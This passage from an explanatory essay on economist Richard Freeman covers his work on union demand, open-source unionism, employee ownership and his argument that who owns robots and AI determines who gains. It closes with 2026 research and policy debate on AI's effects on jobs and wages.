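The size of that gap depends on how seriously one takes the answers. Saying yes to an interviewer has no consequences, whereas a worker in a real election has to think about dues, strikes and an employer who may be campaigning against the union, so some people who say they want a union would vote against one. The answers may also understate support, since some workers may say no only because they expect a fight with management. The 90 percent figure is stronger evidence because union members know what they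 are getting, though people who dislike unions may have avoided union jobs.

The answers about cooperation are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They may mean that workers dislike conflict, or that they doubt any organization can achieve much if management opposes it. Either way, they don't show a large unmet demand for traditional unions. According to the American Academy of Political and Social Science's *About Richard B. Freeman*, the book concludes that workers want above all to be heard by management and to contribute to the organization's success. Paul Osterman, reviewing the book for the journal *Labor History*, thought its findings broadly matched earlier surveys but that no previous effort had been as "sophisticated and convincing".

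### Open-source unionism

Majority voting makes the gap hard to close. If 32 percent of the workers at every nonunion company want a union, unions will lose every election, and millions of people who want a union won't have one.

In 2002 Freeman and Rogers proposed a way around this that they called open-source unionism, after software whose code anyone can use and improve. Unions would accept individual members from any workplace, even where they hadn't won a majority. The internet would make it cheap to give scattered members legal advice, information about pay and a way to contact each other. Members at one company could press their employer together, even without a contract, and some groups might eventually grow into majorities.

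In 2005 Freeman published an article titled "The Advent of Open Source Unionism?", but he has said the idea never took off. One reason may be the public goods problem in his own book on unions, which is that workers gain from better conditions whether or not they pay dues. A traditional union can offer members a contract that management has to honor, while an open-source union mostly offers advice, much of which is free online, and the hope of influence later. Easier communication helps in organizing workers but doesn't solve the public goods problem.

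### Prizes and students

The Society of Labor Economists gave Freeman its Jacob Mincer Award in 2006 for his lifetime contribution to the field. He won the IZA Prize in 2007, awarded by a committee that included the Nobel laureates George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz. The committee cited his "innovative and agenda-setting contributions", especially his work on unions and his use of international comparisons, and credited him with setting the agenda for Labor Studies at the NBER. It also noted his finding, from comparing pay and skills in Germany and the United States, that high wages were not the reason Germany had created so few low-paid service jobs.

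The committee wrote that later work had "nearly always" proved Freeman's first answers correct, which is hard to reconcile with what happened to his early estimates of union productivity. It also credited him with showing that unions raise job satisfaction, but he and Medoff had reported the opposite.

When the American Economic Association made him a Distinguished Fellow in 2016, it cited the breadth of his work, from the job market for graduates and unions to race, inner-city poverty, youth unemployment and homelessness. It also singled out his later research on employee ownership.

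Freeman's best-known student is Alan Krueger, who earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1987 and later chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Krueger and Card compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment.

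## Why did he turn to robots, and what does he say about who gains?

Freeman's interest in robots grew out of his research on employee ownership, which gives workers a stake in their own firm through arrangements such as share trusts, stock options and share purchase plans. He studied it for years with Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse of Rutgers University. They use the term "shared capitalism" to cover employee ownership, profit sharing and gain sharing. Gain sharing pays workers a bonus when their group meets a target such as lower costs.

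### Does shared capitalism work?

Such plans have the same public goods problem as unions. If 1,000 workers divide a firm's profit equally, one who works hard enough to add $1,000 to it gets only $1. For *Shared Capitalism at Work* (2010), Freeman, Blasi, Kruse and their colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 employees at 14 companies and drew on a national survey. Workers with a stake were more likely to stay with the firm. They were also more likely to watch how hard their co-workers worked, which is one way for a group to get around the public goods problem.

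In *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, Freeman (2018) reviewed wider research which found that firms that shared ownership or profits had higher output per worker and higher returns on assets than otherwise comparable firms. In a British study, the gain in value added per worker was about 2.5 percent. In four US surveys between 2002 and 2014, the layoff rate averaged 2.3 percent for workers with a share in their firm and 9.9 percent for workers in firms without employee ownership.

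Better firms may be more likely to choose employee ownership plans. Comparing firms before and after they switched to employee ownership partly tests for this. A meta-analysis found about the same effect in those comparisons as in comparisons between firms with and without employee ownership. But a firm may also introduce a plan because it expects good years. The effect was also small, with a correlation of 0.04, which corresponds to less than 0.2 percent of the variation in firms' performance. Freeman accepts that firms drawn in later by tax breaks would probably gain less than those that chose ownership without them.

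Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets which pay plan. In one, Freeman and three co-authors found that equal sharing motivated lower-ability workers in a team, but the experiment was very different from a company share plan.

Shared capitalism is common in the United States, but most people's stakes are small. About 45 percent of private-sector workers had some form of it in 2014:

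| Form | Share of private-sector workers | Median amount | Mean amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company stock | 19.5% | $10,000 | $45,342 |
| Profit sharing | 35.8% | $2,000 | $8,347 |
| Gain sharing | 25.3% | $2,000 | $7,689 |

The stock figures are the value of the holding, and the others are payments. The means are about four times the medians, partly because managers and well-paid professionals hold more.

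In *The Citizen's Share* (2013), Blasi, Freeman and Kruse made a political case for larger ownership stakes. They traced the idea to the country's founders, who thought a republic needed citizens who owned property. In 1792, George Washington signed a law that gave cod-fishing ships financial relief if their owners shared the proceeds with the crew. In 2014, Freeman gave a different reason for spreading ownership.

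### Work for everyone, but at what pay?

He gave that reason in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014), an article for IZA that he revised in 2015. He used "robot" to mean any machine or program, including AI, that is a good substitute for work people now do. He argued that even if robots become better than people at everything, comparative advantage will leave people the jobs in which the robots' lead is smallest, so he did not predict mass unemployment.

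His example, from a 2016 essay of the same title in Harvard Magazine, is a robot that is twice as good as a person at driving but only 50 percent better at picking blueberries. If a person can make 10 trips or pick 10 crates a day, the robot can make 20 trips or pick 15 crates. If a trip and a crate each sell for $10, the best arrangement is for the robot to drive and the person to pick, which brings in $300 a day, compared with $250 if they swap jobs. If competition from robots halves both prices, the same arrangement is still best, so comparative advantage still guarantees the person a job, but the wage can fall because the person's crates are now worth only $50 a day.

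In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, answered this worry by arguing that workers gain from new technology as long as the supply of labor is less elastic than the supply of capital. Investors can build more machines when machines are profitable, but the number of workers can't increase quickly.

For example, a worker with $100,000 of machinery might produce $60,000 of output a year. Investors get a 10 percent return, or $10,000, and the worker gets the other $50,000. A new technology then raises output to $72,000. At first investors get the whole gain, which raises their return to 22 percent. The higher return attracts investment, and firms add machines until the return falls back to 10 percent. By then each worker has $150,000 of machinery and produces $80,000 a year. Investors get $15,000, and competition for workers has raised pay to $65,000.

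Freeman thought the historical record fit this model well, since over the long run the return to capital had been roughly constant while real wages rose. But in *Who owns the robots rules the world*, he pointed out that Simon had treated all labor as alike and ignored who owned the machines. In 2018 he added the more basic problem that a machine able to substitute almost perfectly for a person adds to the supply of labor, just as another worker would. In Simon's model, pay rose because labor was the scarce input, and with such machines it no longer is.

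Suppose a robot that can do a worker's job costs its owner 20 percent of its price each year, counting wear and the return the money could earn elsewhere. At a price of $250,000, that is $50,000 a year, so a worker paid $50,000 can just compete. If the price halves, the worker has to accept $25,000 or lose the job. Freeman cited estimates that industrial robot prices fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, and by about four-fifths after adjusting for quality.

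He also thought income was already moving toward capital. Labor's share, the part of national income paid as wages, salaries and benefits, fell in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009. It falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay. For example, if output per worker rises by 30 percent and pay by 20 percent, a labor share of 65 percent drops to 60 percent. Capital income is more concentrated than labor income, so a shift toward capital adds to inequality.

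The decline alone doesn't show that robots were the cause. Freeman acknowledged that estimates of the decline vary with how statisticians treat the self-employed and the public sector, and that economists have no independent measure of technology's effect on pay. He noted that trade, immigration and weaker unions had contributed to inequality among workers. Rich countries with much the same technology have very different levels of inequality.

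### The replacement robot

His main argument is a thought experiment. Imagine a robot that can do your job and earn what you earn now. Whether you are better off depends on who owns it. Suppose you earn $50,000, the robot takes over, and you find other work at $20,000:

| | You own the robot | Someone else owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's earnings paid to you | $50,000 | $0 |
| Your new job | $20,000 | $20,000 |
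| **Your income** | **$70,000** | **$20,000** |
| Other owner's income | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The technology and the total are the same in both cases. You lose $30,000 a year if someone else owns the robot, but if you own it, you could skip the new job and still keep your old income.

The example leaves out the price of the robot. At a 5 percent return, replacing $30,000 a year in lost pay takes $600,000 of capital. The median worker who owned company stock held $10,000 of it, which would yield $500 a year at the same return.

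Freeman saw "only one solution", which was for workers to own a substantial part of the machines. Otherwise, he warned, they would become serfs of the machines' owners. He doubted two other ways to share the gains. Unions had historically won workers a share of higher productivity, but they had become nearly irrelevant in the private sector of some countries. Governments could tax and redistribute, but tight budgets and aging populations limited what most could do. He allowed, however, that politics can change in sudden bursts.

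His case against redistribution also applies to his own proposal, because someone has to pay for the $600,000. If the money comes from tax breaks or public funds, spreading ownership is also a form of redistribution, and a government too constrained to pay for welfare would struggle to pay for the proposal.

### From the firm to the whole economy

In the Harvard Magazine essay, Freeman condensed the argument into three "laws of robo-nomics": robots will become better substitutes for people, their cost will fall and push wages down, and income will increasingly come from owning capital. The third law varies between versions. In Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work*, it is that wages fall in occupations that robots enter, and in the 2018 paper, that the technology's effect on incomes depends on who owns it. The earlier versions are forecasts that could turn out wrong, while the 2018 version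 is close to true by definition, since a machine's earnings go to its owner. It leaves open how much machines will earn.

The 2018 paper also changed the remedy. In 2014 Freeman had mentioned pension and mutual funds but thought employee ownership had the most potential. By 2018 he had worked out that extending existing plans to more workers might add only about 5 percent to median income. That would be welcome if wages were rising, but it would not make up for a large shift of income to machines. He therefore wanted workers and citizens to own capital across the whole economy, through three kinds of fund:

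- **Pension funds.** The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1976 that workers would own at least half of American corporate equity through their pensions by 1985. The share leveled off a little above 35 percent. Sweden did better by requiring workers to put an extra 2.5 percent into private investment funds, but people can use that money only after they retire.
- **Mutual funds**, which let individuals buy into many companies at once.
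- **Sovereign wealth funds**, which invest public money. Norway's was worth $1.03 trillion in 2017, or $193,000 per person, and mainly supports government spending. Alaska's pays every resident a yearly dividend, which has ranged from $331 to $3,269. Freeman cited a study that found the dividend increased part-time work without changing overall employment.

Most of these sovereign funds began with oil or other natural resources. Freeman suggested looking for ways to earn a public return on the scientific knowledge that government research produces.

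He has continued to argue for employee ownership. In 2024 he discussed it in relation to AI on the Paychex THRIVE podcast. That December he told a labor law conference that labor's share had "dropped precipitously", according to the University of Louisville's *Harvard Economist touts employee sharing programs in Warns-Render keynote speech* (2024). He appears to have said little in public about AI in 2025 and 2026.

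### Have machines climbed the skill ladder?

Freeman tested his ideas on industrial robots with the Harvard economist George Borjas. In *From Immigrants to Robots*, Borjas and Freeman (2019) treated robots shipped to an American industry as an addition to its labor supply, much as economists treat arriving immigrants. They estimated that one more robot reduced an industry's employment and wages by about as much as two to three more workers would, and by as much as three to four would for some groups. One more immigrant had a far smaller effect.

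There were too few robots between 1996 and 2016 for this to matter much to the labor market as a whole. Borjas and Freeman warned that it could if robot numbers kept growing exponentially. According to the 2018 paper, yearly installations worldwide rose from 112,000 in 2006 to 328,000 in 2016, and the same growth for another 20 years would bring them to about 2.8 million. The estimates are informative about factories, but the warning depends on that growth continuing. An industry-level study also can't easily show whether workers who lose jobs in one industry find them in another.

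Freeman's larger forecast was that machines would take on more skilled work and compete with professionals. His favorite example in 2014 was professors. He thought online video courses had put their replacement "in clear sight", but universities still employ many lecturers. He was closer on AI. In 2018 he relied on a survey in which machine learning experts expected AI to outdo people at writing high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could write competent ones years before that. By early 2026, AI agents were taking over long programming tasks. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026), Paolo Natali quotes an experienced software engineer who now calls himself "more like an AI manager".

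The effect of this on jobs is less clear. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in American payroll records up to June 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10 percent. That leaves the exposed group 19 percent behind (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from 15 percent in July 2025.

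The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and they came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and their employment grew in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This partly fits Freeman's forecast, since AI has reached educated occupations, but the losses there have fallen on newcomers. The gap has also appeared more in employment than in base pay, whereas Freeman told economists to look at wages first.

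The economist Jed Kolko doubts that anyone can yet attribute such patterns to AI. In a March 2026 analysis for Brookings, he called the evidence inconclusive. One study he reviewed found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. Another found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and attributed the decline to rising interest rates. In a July interview, EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), Kolko still saw few meaningful differences between exposed and other jobs.

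Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they account for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. They concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. They call their results descriptive, not causal. Young workers in exposed occupations are clearly having a harder time in these payroll data, but we don't know how much of that is due to AI.

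### Who would get the shares?

If employers adjust mainly by not hiring, employee ownership doesn't help graduates whom no firm hires, because they never receive shares. People who lose their jobs stop earning new shares and often have to sell the ones they have. The workers who remain may do very well. American Compass, a conservative think tank, quotes an executive at an employee-owned manufacturer as saying that some employee owners love robots because they "work all night and they don't take any profit-sharing". Natali wants displaced workers to stay on as owners of the capital that replaced them, which would require plans that don't end with the job. Freeman's citizen funds would serve unhired graduates and displaced workers better than company shares do, since people would qualify whether or not they had a job.

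A familiar objection is that employee owners can lose their jobs and savings together if the firm fails. Blasi, Kruse and the financial economist Harry Markowitz estimated that workers should keep no more than 10 to 15 percent of their assets in their own firm. Freeman replies that many employee-owned firms also offer separate, diversified pensions, and that their lower rates of bankruptcy and layoffs suggest the limit may be too cautious. But those rates come from ordinary recessions and may not hold for firms that AI makes obsolete. Company shares alone can also do little within the limit, since a worker who held the full $600,000 in one firm would need total assets of $4 million to $6 million.

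Owning part of your employer also differs from owning the robots. If a translation agency loses its customers to an AI company, the agency's employee owners lose too. Broad funds would help here too, if they held shares in the companies that gained.

People without wealth still need a way to acquire capital. Saving is slow. A worker who earns $50,000 and invests 2.5 percent of it each year at a 5 percent return has about $151,000 after 40 years, a quarter of what she needs. A public fund could give everyone a share from the start, but it would have to be enormous. To match Norway's fund per person in 2017, the United States would have needed about $63 trillion, roughly nine times what all the world's sovereign wealth funds held.

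### Steering AI or restoring bargaining power

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson would try to change the technology itself. In The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), they define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Tools that create new tasks for people always do this, and tools that automate existing tasks do not. Other tools, such as those that let a new group of workers do what once took a specialist, may or may not. They think companies invest too little in pro-worker AI because they expect automation to be more profitable and because the field is preoccupied with building machines that exceed all human abilities. Their nine proposals include taxing labor and equipment more evenly, directing public grants and giving workers a say in how firms use AI.

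Freeman mostly took the direction of technology as given. If policy can steer it, his first law is not inevitable and workers need much less capital to protect their living standards. A possible reply from his 2018 paper is that whenever a new task pays people well, firms have a reason to build a machine that does it more cheaply. Steering could then delay the replacement of workers without stopping it. Even a delay would be valuable, because workers take a long time to build up savings.

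Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, regard AI as one more technological shock. They argued in a May 2026 webinar that technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who benefits (notes in Economic Policy Institute, 2026). They would strengthen social insurance, make it easier to form unions and keep unemployment low. Freeman's observation that inequality differs widely among countries with the same technology supports their argument.

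But a union has little bargaining power over a firm that can replace its members cheaply. The institute's economists also said that if they are wrong and AI does greatly reduce the value of labor, "Ownership has to be redistributed".
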